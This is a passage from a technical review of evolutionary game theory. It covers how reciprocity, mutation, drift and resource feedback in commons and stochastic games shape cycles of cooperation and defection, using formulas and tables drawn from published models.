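Mutants who cooperate less then start to spread. The pasture keeps improving until the herders' cooperation rate drops below 50%. It then begins to thin, but it is still good enough that overuse gives a higher payoff than restraint, and the strategy shifts to (0.71, 0.20). By then n is back at 0.69 and falling. Restraint gives the higher payoff again, and cooperative mutants take over, though the pasture keeps thinning until cooperation passes 50%. The population then returns to where it began.

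In this game, a population stays on whichever closed loop it starts on. When β and γ are equal, whether restraint is advantageous depends only on r and n. An arc has the same r at equal distances on either side of its midpoint, so the second half of each loop mirrors the first and the loop closes exactly. Donation games with b0 > b1 have these neutral orbits.

Neutral orbits are fragile because they depend on conditions such as θ = 1. According to Mandal and colleagues' stability formula for other values of θ, the swings in this game fade if restraint restores the resource faster than overuse degrades it, and grow if the reverse is true.

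### Why swings fade or grow

If β and γ differ, the symmetry breaks. As among one-shot players, the oscillations grow when the more common move has the advantage, which happens if β > γ, and fade when the less common move does.

With θ = 1, the swings near an equilibrium with stock n grow or fade according to the sign of

(1 − n)(β0 − γ0) + n(β1 − γ1).

If the real part of the equilibrium's complex eigenvalues is negative, small oscillations around the equilibrium fade and the population settles at partial depletion. If it is positive, the equilibrium is unstable and the oscillations grow. A change from the first case to the second as some payoff varies is called a Hopf bifurcation.

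With rewards and fines, β − γ is the fine minus the reward. Oscillations therefore grow where the institution collects more than it pays out in a mixed encounter, and fade where it pays out more. To keep conditions steady, the institution has to run a deficit, and the model doesn't specify who covers it.

Oscillations can also grow at some stock levels and fade at others in the same system. Suppose the fine exceeds the reward by 0.1 on a bare pasture, and the reward exceeds the fine by 0.1 on a full one. Equilibria with a stock below one half are then unstable, and those above one half are stable. Swings around a low equilibrium grow at first, but as they widen they reach stock levels where they are damped. The growth and damping can balance, producing a limit cycle.

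### The published example

Mandal and colleagues illustrate the onset of oscillation with b0 = 2, b1 = 2.2 and c = 1. They set the fine at 1.6 in the depleted state and 0.5 in the full state, fix the reward in the full state at 0.5, and vary the reward in the depleted state. The population settles when the depleted-state reward is above 1.6 and oscillates when it is below. They examine a reward of 1.5 in detail.

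| | R | S | T | P | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resource | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Full resource | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the resource is depleted, cooperation is the dominant move because R0 is above T0 and S0 is above P0, so players in this example don't face a social dilemma at every stock level. One-shot players with these payoffs would also escape full depletion. By the condition of Weitz and colleagues, their swings would also grow and approach a heteroclinic cycle once the reward drops below 1.6, the same threshold as for reciprocating players, so reciprocity doesn't cause the oscillation here.

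Because β1 equals γ1, the expression that decides stability is 0.1(1 − n). This is positive at every stock below 1, so the whole line of equilibria is unstable at once. With a reward of 1.7 the whole line would be stable, and at exactly 1.6 every population near an equilibrium follows a neutral orbit. In an ordinary Hopf bifurcation, the cycles start tiny and grow as the payoffs move past the critical value. Here, even a reward of 1.59 leads to swings that grow until p or q reaches the edge of the square, though they take more cycles to get there than with a lower reward.

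What happens at the edge depends on the population's distance from TFT, which stays constant inside the square.

| Distance from TFT | Share of the square | Outcome with a reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | 20% | full preservation from any stock, without cycling |
| 0.50 to 0.71 | 20% | growing swings that end in full preservation |
| above 0.71 | 61% | swings that never end |

For instance, a population that starts near (0.58, 0.42) with the stock near 0.72 is 0.6 away from TFT. It circles in widening loops until it reaches the right-hand edge at (1, 0.6). Restraint gives the higher payoff there at every stock level, so the population stays and the pasture fills. A larger reward would damp the swings but leave these herders worse off, with a partly depleted pasture.

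A population 0.9 from TFT reaches the right-hand edge at (1, 0.9), where everybody cooperates and forgives nearly every defection. It stays there until the stock n rises above 0.66, when less cooperative mutants begin to invade. The population then moves down its arc, the stock falls, and cooperation recovers until the population is back at (1, 0.9). Because each cycle leaves the edge from the same strategy at the same stock, the oscillations settle at a constant size. This is a limit cycle, but it is kept from growing by the limits on p and q, since the payoffs alone would not stop it.

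Mandal and colleagues show two populations approaching a single cycle, one starting at (0.19, 0.81) with n = 0.28 and the other at (0.15, 0.80) with n = 0.85. Their distances from TFT are 1.15 and 1.17, so they move on separate arcs and can't share exactly the same cycle while they stay inside the square. The arcs are close enough to look alike in a plot. The populations could come together only at the edges, since a population at p = 0 can keep lowering q, which changes its distance from TFT.

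Both starting strategies are also contrarian, with r around −0.6. The plotted cycle correctly illustrates the equations, but it has little bearing on herders who respond to restraint with restraint. Such herders belong among the populations closest to TFT, where the same payoffs lead to a full pasture.

### Fines and swings among one-shot players

Oscillations also occur in models without reciprocity when an institution fines defectors. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) analyses a punishment that applies to defectors only when the resource is scarce. A partly depleted state exists only if the punishment exceeds the average gain from defecting at the mix of cooperators and defectors that just maintains the resource. For some payoffs, a Hopf bifurcation at a critical level of punishment then produces periodic oscillations around that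 level. Raising a fine can therefore prevent depletion without stabilising the resource.

In a fishery, stronger fines can instead stop lasting oscillations. Sarkar (2023), in *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, takes the inspection scheme of Chen and Szolnoki and adds predators that eat the fish. With a regrowth rate of 0.8, an expected fine of 0.01 leaves overfishing profitable whenever the stock is above about 3% of its maximum, and in simulations the fish stock and the fishers' behavior keep oscillating. An expected fine of 0.05 leads to a steady mixture of obedient and disobedient fishers, and 0.25 makes everyone obey. Without the predators, the same scheme has no lasting oscillations at any level of the fine, so the weak fine alone doesn't explain them.

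The way players copy each other can also cause lasting oscillations. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) finds that when the rate of copying doesn't rise in proportion to the difference in payoffs, the heteroclinic cycle of the one-shot model can start to repel nearby paths. If the equilibrium inside it is unstable too, paths from both sides end up on a stable limit cycle between them. A lasting oscillation in a real commons could therefore come from the payoffs, the institution's fines, predators or the way users imitate one another, so it would not be enough to tell whether the users reciprocate. Chance drift among forgiving players can also start cycles, even when the resource never changes.

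## How reciprocators are invaded

The oscillations in the previous section depended on payoffs that change with the pasture's stock, but cooperation can also rise and fall when b and c stay fixed. Mistakes, chance and newcomers then drive the cycle. Forgiving players replace strict ones, the population drifts until it is too forgiving, and defectors invade.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and everyone plays ALLD, so everyone earns 0. A single TFT player does no better, because it defects against defectors. It gains only from meeting another TFT player. Even if the two make occasional mistakes and cooperate only half the time, each earns 0.5 per round from the other. More forgiving reciprocators need more company, since a player with (1, q) loses cq per round to every defector. They earn more than ALLD players once their share of the population exceeds

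cq/[(b − c)(1 − q)],

which is 11% for (1, 0.1), for example.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call this hurdle an invasion barrier in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). In a very large population, reciprocators can overcome it only if several appear at once or live close together. In a small population, a single reciprocator can overcome it by luck. Baek and colleagues calculate that one TFT player has a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of 100 in which everyone else plays ALLD. A mutant that earned exactly what the others earn would have a 1% chance.

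Once TFT players are common, they lose half of their potential earnings to their own mistakes. If they err once in a hundred moves, a newcomer playing (0.99, 0.3) cooperates with them about 95% of the time and earns 0.93 per round, while they earn 0.5 with each other. Forgiving strategies therefore replace TFT, and ALLC can replace it for the same reason.

As long as nobody makes a mistake, players who always return cooperation earn b − c from one another whatever their q. A more forgiving strategy therefore has no advantage, but it can still spread by chance, through neutral drift. Nothing stops the drift before it reaches ALLC, and a single ALLD player among ALLC players earns 2 per round while they earn 1. Defectors then take over, returning the population to its starting state.

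In their 1988 working paper, Nowak and Sigmund credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with the argument that ALLC can drift into a population of TFT players and allow ALLD to invade. They also report heteroclinic cycles that need no drift. Their article on oscillations in reciprocity followed in 1989.

### When defectors can enter

Among players who all return cooperation, defectors spread when average forgiveness exceeds 1 − c/b, the familiar limit on generosity. Because only the average matters, a population can contain many players who forgive everything and still keep defectors out. For example, in a mixture of (1, 0.1) and ALLC with b = 2 and c = 1, defectors can spread only once more than 44% of the players use ALLC.

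Defectors can enter a population without taking it over. An ALLC player loses 1 per round to a defector, while a player with (1, 0.1) loses only 0.1, so defectors mostly drive out the ALLC players they depend on. The table shows the outcomes under replicator dynamics after a few defectors arrive.

| Share of ALLC before defectors arrive | What the defectors do |
|---|---|
| 40% | decline from the start |
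| 50% | reach about 1.5%, then decline |
| 70% | reach about 35%, then decline |
| 95% | take over |

Small waves of defectors thus protect a cooperative population, because each one removes some of the players who forgive too much. The population is in danger when no defectors appear for a long time and ALLC becomes nearly universal.

When players make mistakes, selection raises q to the limit, and chance has to carry the population only slightly further. Beyond the limit, adaptive dynamics lowers both p and q, and the ratio of p's rate of decline to q's is q to 1 − p. At (0.99, 0.5), p falls fifty times as fast as q. The population becomes less willing to return cooperation but stays almost as forgiving, which is the worst combination for keeping defectors out.

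### Cycles in finite populations

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation of 100 random strategies went through the early steps of the cycle and usually stopped at a GTFT-like strategy. The simulation was deterministic once the strategies had been drawn, so the survivors could not drift. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied a finite population in which mutation keeps reintroducing ALLC, ALLD and TFT. The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. It could spend almost all its time at TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium of the three, meaning the only strategy to which both others are worse replies. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) mathematically derives such stochastic quasi-cycles, which are swings sustained by random events in a finite population.

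Two years later, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) reached the opposite result for a game that never ends and in which players make mistakes. With ALLC, ALLD and TFT available, large populations with rare mutations spend almost all their time at ALLD. This is largely because of mistakes. Without them, an ALLC mutant can replace TFT only by drift, with probability 1/N in a population of N players. With them, ALLC earns nearly twice as much as TFT among TFT players, and its chance of taking over stays well above zero however large the population is. TFT's chance of taking over an ALLD population shrinks exponentially as the population grows, so a large population leaves cooperation much more easily than defection.

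The paper adds the memory-one strategy win-stay, lose-shift. After one accidental defection, two players who use it punish each other for one round and then return to cooperation. They also exploit ALLC players, so ALLC can't drift in. But they cooperate with an ALLD player every second round. Win-stay, lose-shift prevails if b/c is above 2 and TFT is also available. Without TFT to break up the ALLD population first, b/c must be above 3 at least.

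Another set of calculations, for a population of 10,000 with c = 1, includes one forgiving strategy, (1, q). The population never spends more than 2% of its time at ALLC and TFT.

| b | Forgiveness q | Limit, 1 − c/b | ALLD | (1, q) | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 36% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 95% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 30% | 67% | 2% |
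| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 89% | 6% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2% | 5% | 93% |

A forgiving strategy does well when its q is far below the highest value at which it can resist defectors in theory, but almost disappears when q equals that limit. A strategy at the limit is therefore a poor one to rely on in a population that has to recover from defection repeatedly.

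Defection isn't permanent either. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) is part of a line of research showing that any strategy, cooperative or not, can be undermined by some combination of mutants. The important question is therefore how long a population stays at each stage.

### Small steps and long jumps

Under adaptive dynamics, a population that reaches (1, q) with q below the limit stays there, because no small change in p or q increases a player's payoff and an infinite population doesn't drift.

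A finite population drifts along the right-hand edge of the square. Suppose players make no mistakes, and mutants that change only q by about s appear at a rate μ per player per generation. A population of N produces Nμ such mutants per generation, and each takes over with probability 1/N. On average μ of them succeed per generation, whatever the population's size. The average time the population needs to drift from q up to the limit L is then

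(L² − q²)/(μs²) generations.

With L = 0.5, q = 0.2 and μ = 0.001, this is about 2.1 million generations if s is 0.01 and 21,000 if s is 0.1. Small mutations make a cooperative endpoint look permanent partly because the drift takes so long. A simulation of 100,000 generations would probably show steady cooperation in the first case and several collapses in the second.

Mutants can also come from anywhere on the square. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, Imhof and Nowak (2010) introduce one such mutant at a time into a finite population, calculate its chance of taking over, and let it take over or die out before the next one arrives. By removing particular strategies from the set of possible mutants, they find that TFT is only a weak catalyst for cooperation, while ALLC strongly promotes the return of defection.

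LaPorte and Nowak simplify the process so that a newcomer takes over whenever it earns more against the residents than they earn against one another. When the residents are in the cooperation-rewarding zone, every more cooperative newcomer takes over, even one outside the zone. For residents at (0.9, 0.2), with b = 2 and c = 1, five sixths of the area of strategies that can take over is outside the zone. Selection itself can therefore move the population out of the zone in a single takeover. After that, less cooperative newcomers take over, and the population moves towards defection.

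Populations return to the zone in the same way. When the residents are outside the zone and almost never cooperate, about a quarter of the successful newcomers are inside it, near the bottom edge of the square. These newcomers cooperate even less than the residents, but they respond strongly to cooperation. Once they have taken over, more cooperative strategies can replace them. Neither jump happens under adaptive dynamics, so a population stays on the side of the zone's boundary where it started.

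Long jumps therefore endanger cooperation, but they also allow a population to regain it. If one newcomer in 10,000 takes over regardless of its payoff, the population in the simplified process cooperates more than half the time only when c is below about 0.225b. The limit rises to about 0.29b if nobody uses a contrarian strategy. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) found less cooperation when mutants resembled their parents more closely than when they were drawn evenly from a set of deterministic strategies.

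### How often newcomers arrive

Most of these calculations assume that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) drops that assumption. In its simulations, each player occasionally adopts a random strategy, and otherwise compares its payoff with another player's and tends to copy that player's strategy if it earned more.

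The smallest example has 100 players who use ALLD, ALLC or (1, 0.1), with b = 1 and c = 0.7. Because c is high relative to b, the limit on forgiveness is only 0.3.

| Chance that a player picks a random strategy | What the population does |
|---|---|
| 1 | each strategy has a third of the players, 57% cooperation |
| 0.025 to 0.063 | mostly (1, 0.1), about 90% cooperation |
| 0.004 or less | nearly always ALLD |

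Frequent newcomers help cooperation in two ways. Some are reciprocators, so a population of defectors more often contains enough reciprocators to clear the invasion barrier. Others are defectors, whose constant presence gives (1, 0.1) a slight advantage over ALLC and so stops the drift, as the small waves of defectors described above do. When Tkadlec and colleagues replace ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation is high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, which confirms that cooperation is lost through the drift to ALLC.

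The same pattern appears when players can use any reactive strategy. With rare mutations, populations barely cooperate if c is above 0.5b. With a mutation rate of 0.01 and 100 or 200 players, they cooperate a great deal even above that threshold. At much higher rates, mutation overwhelms selection and cooperation falls again. Random variation in behaviour promotes cooperation even when it isn't inherited.

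Experiments suggest that people try out random strategies far too often for the rare-mutation calculations to apply, so those calculations probably overstate how long human groups would remain stuck in defection.

### Large populations that almost always cooperate

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports the most optimistic result so far. In populations of 1,000 or more, the evolutionary process reached nearly the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma the paper covered, including donation games with c as high as 0.997b. This appears to contradict decades of work in which cooperation needed c to be small relative to b.

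The process is close to that of Tkadlec and colleagues, and the results agree at their population size. The table gives the median cooperation rate among players who remember the last two rounds of a donation game with c at about 0.95b.

| Number of players | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

These populations still cycle between cooperation and defection, but the spells differ in length. Nowak measured the spells at c = 0.95b among players who remember one round, and found that cooperation still typically ends because reciprocators drift towards too much leniency. When mutants are very rare, a spell of defection lasts about 270,000 generations with 100 players and 80,000 with 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, it lasts a few hundred generations. Defection ends once mutation supplies a group of TFT-like players, which happens quickly in a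 large population with frequent mutation.

The effect of mutation on how long spells of cooperation last also depends on population size. More mutation only shortens them with 100 players, but with 1,000 players a mutation rate of about 0.0003 lengthens them to around 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times as long as when mutants are very rare. They last longer because a varied community of reciprocators drifts towards ALLC more slowly.

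In the rare-mutation calculations of Imhof and colleagues, by contrast, a larger population makes it harder for TFT to replace ALLD, because a single mutant has to overcome a barrier that grows with the number of players. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, ten mutants arrive in every generation and can overcome the barrier together. A large population therefore hinders cooperation when mutations are very rare and helps it when they are common.

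The results also depend heavily on how mutants are chosen. Each of the four probabilities in a memory-one strategy has a one-in-three chance of being practically 0 and a one-in-three chance of being practically 1, so on average one mutant in 81 is practically TFT. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one mutant in 100 million would come within 0.01 of TFT on all four. This bias towards extremes is reasonable for people, who probably find "always return a favour" easier to adopt than "return 83% of favours", but without it many games no longer reached the maximum payoff.

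Some other settings also favour cooperation. Even players with the shortest memory know their own last move, so none are limited to reactive strategies. Players make mistakes only about once in 10,000 moves, and efficiency drops in some games when the rate nears one in 100. Selection has to be strong enough to reward reciprocators but not so strong that nobody copies a less successful player, because the population then gets trapped in defection. When c is 0.99b, cooperation fails entirely in populations below about 2,500 players. Adaptive dynamics, the method behind the commons results of Mandal and colleagues, makes the opposite assumptions on two of the most important points: mutants are rare, and they differ only slightly from the residents.

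### What a collapse does to a pasture

None of the populations in these studies shares a resource, so the conclusions below are inferences from combining the studies' results with the resource equation in the earlier sections.

While everyone defects, ln[n/(1 − n)] falls steadily at the rate ε, and while everyone cooperates it rises at the rate θε. If θ = 1, a depleted pasture therefore needs a spell of cooperation as long as the spell of defection that depleted it to recover. Over many cycles, the pasture is full most of the time if the average cooperation rate is above 1/(1 + θ). If the average is below that, the pasture is bare most of the time, even if every collapse is followed by a recovery.

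For θ = 1 the threshold is one half. The 100 players in the simplest case of Baek and colleagues spend 62% of their time at ALLD, so their pasture would be bare. A thousand players who cooperate 97% of the time would usually have a full pasture. It would still empty now and then, because a spell of defection that is short in Nowak's simulations can last a few hundred generations, and overuse can strip a pasture in fifty.

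The payoffs also change if restraint is worth less when the grass is thin. The table uses the earlier example, with c = 1, b0 = 1.5 and b1 = 3.

| | Full pasture | Bare pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on forgiveness | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Share that (1, 0.01) needs to beat ALLD | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share that (1, 0.1) needs | 6% | 22% |
| Share that (1, 0.3) needs | 21% | 86% |

Herders who forgive half of all defections are safe on a full pasture, but defectors can invade them once n drops below one third. After a collapse, only strict reciprocators have a realistic chance of restarting cooperation. They gain less from one another than they would on good grass, and they have to keep their forgiveness below the lower limit until the pasture recovers, which may take as long as the defectors dominated. Mistakes favour more forgiving players, which pushes the population back towards that limit. Collapses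 therefore last longer on a pasture than they would with fixed payoffs. If restraint is worth more when grass is scarce, however, a collapse makes recovery easier.

*The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) shows how a falling b/c can undo cooperation, though in its model mutation rather than a resource changes the payoffs. The 100 players use memory-one strategies and begin with b = 3 and c = 1. Mutants can then raise both b and c along the line b = 1.25c + 1.75. Among cooperators a higher b − c is an advantage, so both increase. But b/c falls, which lowers the limit on forgiveness from 0.67 to 0.38 by the time c reaches 5. Defectors take over, and the average payoff often drops although mutual cooperation has become more valuable. Cooperation survives if b rises while c stays the same. On a thinning pasture b falls while c stays the same, which also lowers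 b/c but makes mutual restraint less valuable.

Whether a real commons would resemble the pessimistic or the optimistic models depends partly on how many people share it. At b = 1.5 and c = 1, the cost of cooperation is two thirds of its benefit, and cooperation succeeds easily at that ratio in Nowak's large populations. A village of a hundred herders is closer in size to the populations in which cooperation often fails when its cost is high. Frequent experimentation would help such a village, as it does in the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, provided that some herders try strict reciprocity before the grass is gone.

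## When the resource changes within one relationship

In the models so far, the pasture hardly changes while two herders deal with each other. A herder who overuses it gets less restraint from the neighbour in later rounds, but the grass thins too slowly to affect the herder's own payoff. If a round is a grazing season, these models omit an important effect, because herders who strip the pasture this summer graze their own animals on thinner grass next summer.

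### A good game and a poor game

Game theorists describe this situation as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In each round, the players are in one of several states, each with its own payoffs. The current state, the players' moves and sometimes chance determine the next state. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, study how strategies evolve when players' choices change the resource. In their main example, two players move between two donation games. Cooperating costs 1 in both, but the partner receives b1 = 2 in the good game and only b2 = 1.2 in the poor one. If both players cooperate, they play the good game in the next round. If either defects, they play the poor game. Two herders on thin grass can therefore restore it by both limiting their grazing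 for one season.

The simulated population had 100 players. Each used one of the 16 memory-one strategies that prescribe a definite move after every outcome, and made the wrong move once in a thousand rounds. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally tried a random strategy. When Hilbe and colleagues ran this process with the good game in every round, and again with the poor game in every round, players mostly defected both times. When the players' moves determined the next game, cooperation quickly rose towards 100%.

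The feedback explains this difference, because the players could choose from the same strategies in all three cases. In this example the last round's moves determine the current game, so a player who remembers them learns nothing more by looking at the pasture. Feedback would not have been enough without repetition, because one-shot players lose the resource whenever defection dominates in every state.

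### What a defector loses

According to Hilbe and colleagues, defectors lose twice. A partner who reciprocates cooperates less with them, and both players move to the poor game.

Cooperation in the simulations depended on win-stay, lose-shift, a memory-one strategy that cooperates only after both players made the same move. Suppose two players using it are cooperating in the good game, and one defects once before returning to the strategy.

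| Round | Game | Moves | Defector's payoff | Payoff without the defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | one defects, the other cooperates | b1 | b1 − c |
| 2 | poor | both defect | 0 | b1 − c |
| 3 | poor | both cooperate | b2 − c | b1 − c |

In the fourth round they are back where they started. Defecting therefore brings no gain if b1 + 0 + (b2 − c) is at most 3(b1 − c), which simplifies to

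2b1 − b2 ≥ 2c.

In the example, the defector gets 2.2 over the three rounds instead of 3. The same condition rules out constant defection. An ALLD player's partner cooperates in every second round, but always in the poor game, so the ALLD player earns b2/2 per round, or 0.6 instead of 1.

In a fixed game, b1 and b2 are equal and the condition becomes b ≥ 2c. The good game is exactly on that boundary, because a single defection and steady cooperation both earn 3 over three rounds. The poor game is far below it. With b2 at 1.2, the feedback lowers the benefit required in the good game from 2 to 1.6.

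The feedback helped most when b1 was between about 1.5 and 2.5. Below that range even the double loss didn't deter defectors, and above it players cooperated in the good game without any feedback. When relationships lasted between 10 and 100 rounds on average, players cooperated a good deal in all three setups, mostly by cooperating until a defection and then never again. Few of these relationships lasted long enough for a mistake to set off the permanent retaliation. In much longer relationships, only the changing game sustained cooperation.

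### How forgiving a reciprocator can be

Reactive players can't use win-stay, lose-shift, but the feedback helps them too. The limits on forgiveness below are newly derived from the rules of the two-state example and are not a result of Hilbe and colleagues.

Suppose everyone uses (1, q), so that they always return cooperation and forgive a defection with probability q. They cooperate in the good game and earn b1 − c per round. A player who switches to ALLD is always in the poor game and meets cooperation with probability q, which yields b2q per round. ALLD therefore earns no more than the others if

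q ≤ (b1 − c)/b2.

Now suppose a player defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The player gets b1 in the first round and b2q − c, on average, in the second. With probability 1 − q the partner retaliates in the second round. This keeps the pair in the poor game for a third round, in which the player earns b2 − c. The total is no better than steady cooperation if

q ≤ (2b1 − b2 − c)/b1.

A player who defects in every second round faces this second limit too, and no more elaborate plan does better against a partner who reacts only to the last move. The strategy (1, q) is therefore a best response to itself if

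q ≤ min{(b1 − c)/b2, (2b1 − b2 − c)/b1}.

With b1 = 2, b2 = 1.2 and c = 1, the two limits are 0.83 and 0.90, so players can forgive up to 83% of defections. Under the fixed-game limit of 1 − c/b, they could forgive at most 50% if they played only the good game and 17% if they played only the poor game.

The limit set by ALLD is the lower of the two whenever b1 − b2 is less than c. If b1 − b2 is at least c, both limits are 1 or more, and even ALLC players can resist defectors, because someone who defects against them saves c but loses b1 − b2 in the next round. In an earlier example, the benefit was 3 on a full pasture and 1.5 on a bare one, the cost was 1, and herders could forgive two thirds of defections. If one season's overuse turned the full pasture into the bare one, they could forgive every defection, because each herder would hold back to protect their own grazing next season, however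 the neighbour responded.

Forgiveness is also more valuable when the resource reacts. After one accidental defection, two (1, q) players spend an average of 1/q rounds in the poor game. That is about six rounds if q is 0.17, two if it is 0.5 and 1.2 if it is 0.83. Players who use win-stay, lose-shift always spend two rounds there.

### Keeping cooperation and starting it

The limits on forgiveness apply to players who already cooperate. For other reactive strategies, a payoff formula for the two-state example shows which way selection pushes. Suppose a player cooperates in a share x of rounds and the partner, who uses (p, q), in a share y. The player receives b2 whenever the partner cooperates. The player gets a further b1 − b2 if both had also cooperated in the round before. Two reactive players' moves in the same round are statistically independent in the long run, so both cooperate in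 a share xy of rounds, and the partner then cooperates again with probability p. The payoff is

b2y + (b1 − b2)pxy − cx.

In a population where everyone uses (p, q) and cooperates at the rate C, slightly more cooperation therefore pays if

b2r + (b1 − b2)pC(1 + r) > c.

The first term is the return from reciprocity, calculated with the poor game's benefit. The second is the return from playing the good game more often, and it grows with the cooperation rate. A mutant's payoff still depends only on how often it cooperates, so populations move along the same circular arcs around TFT. The next table gives the return on one more act of cooperation for three strategies. The cost is 1, so cooperation increases wherever the return is above 1.

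| Strategy | Cooperation rate | Poor game only | Good game only | Game depends on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 75% | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 67% | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| (0.6, 0.05) | 11% | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.74 |

The population at (0.8, 0.4) would become less cooperative in either fixed game, but with feedback it becomes more cooperative. The population at (0.6, 0.05) would recover if it always played the good game, but with feedback it rarely does, and its cooperation declines. Feedback thus protects existing cooperation but makes it harder to build cooperation from scratch, at least in small steps.

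At p = 1, the condition gives the second limit on forgiveness, 0.90. Players who forgive between 83% and 90% of defections are safe from mutants who are slightly less cooperative, but an ALLD mutant would earn more than they do. In a fixed game the two limits are equal.

### When the damage arrives

In the main example, the resource suffers after any defection. Hilbe and colleagues also tested every other rule of this kind. Each outcome of a round (both players cooperate, one does, or neither does) can lead to the good game or the poor one, which makes eight rules. Players spent more of their time in the good game under six of them, but cooperated under only the two in which mutual cooperation leads to the good game and mutual defection to the poor one.

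If mutual defection leaves the resource in good condition, the third round in the calculation for win-stay, lose-shift takes place in the good game. The requirement is then b1 ≥ 2c again, and feedback no longer helps. Whether a lone defection degrades the resource makes no difference to these players, because both defect in the next round and get 0 in either game.

Whether a lone defection degrades the resource matters to reactive players. If only mutual defection thins the pasture, someone who defects once against a (1, q) player and then cooperates again never leaves the good game, so the limit on forgiveness falls from 0.83 back to 0.5. Reciprocators more forgiving than that can sustain cooperation only if the resource degrades after the first defection.

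Hilbe and colleagues tested the timing of damage in groups of four. Each player could contribute 1 to a common pool, which was multiplied by a factor that depended on how many had contributed in the previous round, then shared equally among the four. When everyone contributed in every round, each player earned 0.6.

| Damage to the resource | Factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
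|---|---|---|---|
| immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| none | 1.6 throughout | 15% | 0.09 |

Players earned the most with the most fragile resource, although its multiplication factors were never higher than those of the other resources and were often lower. Even delayed damage, which occurs only after nobody has contributed, raised cooperation from 15% to 68%.

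Hilbe and colleagues explain the ranking by the payoff of a lone ALLD player among players who use win-stay, lose-shift. They describe this payoff as lowest when damage is immediate. Without mistakes, however, the ALLD player earns the same under immediate, gradual and delayed damage, because the others cooperate only after a round in which everyone defected, and by then the factor has dropped to 1 in all three cases. The advantage of immediate damage more likely comes from groups in which some players keep contributing after a defection, since others can exploit them as long as the factor stays above 1.

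The ranking was the same when two players shared a resource that took several rounds to run down. Mutual defection moved the resource one step down a three-step scale, mutual cooperation moved it one step up, and a lone defection left it unchanged. The size of the effect depended on how low the benefit was at the bottom step. With a benefit of 1.8 at the top and 1.4 at the bottom, players cooperated 63% of the time with immediate damage, 57% with gradual damage, 53% with delayed damage and 45% with none. Cooperation disappeared in every version when players cared only about the current round.

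### Recovery that is too easy or impossible

A pasture may take more than one season to recover. Hilbe and colleagues modelled slow recovery by letting mutual cooperation in the poor game restore the good game only with some probability. With b1 = 1.9 and b2 = 1.4, cooperation was highest when restoration was possible but not certain.

If recovery is impossible, the first mistake leaves the players in the poor game for good, and its benefit is too low to support cooperation. A population using win-stay, lose-shift then gave way after about 24 newcomers on average. With certain recovery it withstood about 930. Certain recovery has a drawback of its own, though. It helps opportunists who cooperate just long enough to restore the pasture, overuse it once it is good, and start again. Against win-stay, lose-shift they earn

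[b2 − c + (average benefit in the next round)]/3

per round, which is 0.77 if recovery is certain and 0.63 if it happens one time in five. The players they exploit would earn 0.9 among themselves. Slow recovery makes exploitation less attractive, but it also prolongs the damage from honest mistakes, so the best speed lies in between.

The same trade-off appears when defection temporarily closes the resource, as overfishing might close a fishery. In this time-out game, nobody earns anything until the resource reopens, which happens with a fixed probability each round. Among unconditional cooperators, a defector saves c and then loses b1 − c in each round of the closure. Cooperation is therefore stable if the chance of reopening is at most (b1 − c)/c. With b1 = 1.5 and c = 1, this means the closure must last at least two rounds on average.

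A risk of permanent closure can also help if it is small enough. In another version, each defection carried a small risk of ending the relationship. Without that risk, the most successful strategy was never to forgive, and a population that used it earned only a third of the maximum, because one mistake ended cooperation for good. A risk of about one in a thousand per defection made win-stay, lose-shift stable and raised payoffs sharply. Larger risks encouraged even more cooperation but lowered payoffs, because mistakes ended too many relationships.

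Feedback can also hinder cooperation if it favours whoever defects first. Hilbe and colleagues describe a game in which the first player to defect while the other cooperates gains a permanent advantage, much as a herder might fence off the best grazing. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, however long the relationship lasts.

### Knowing the state of the resource

When the last moves don't reveal the state, observing it may help or hurt players. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares populations that know the state with populations that don't, using b1 = 1.8, b2 = 1.3, c = 1 and an error rate of 1%.

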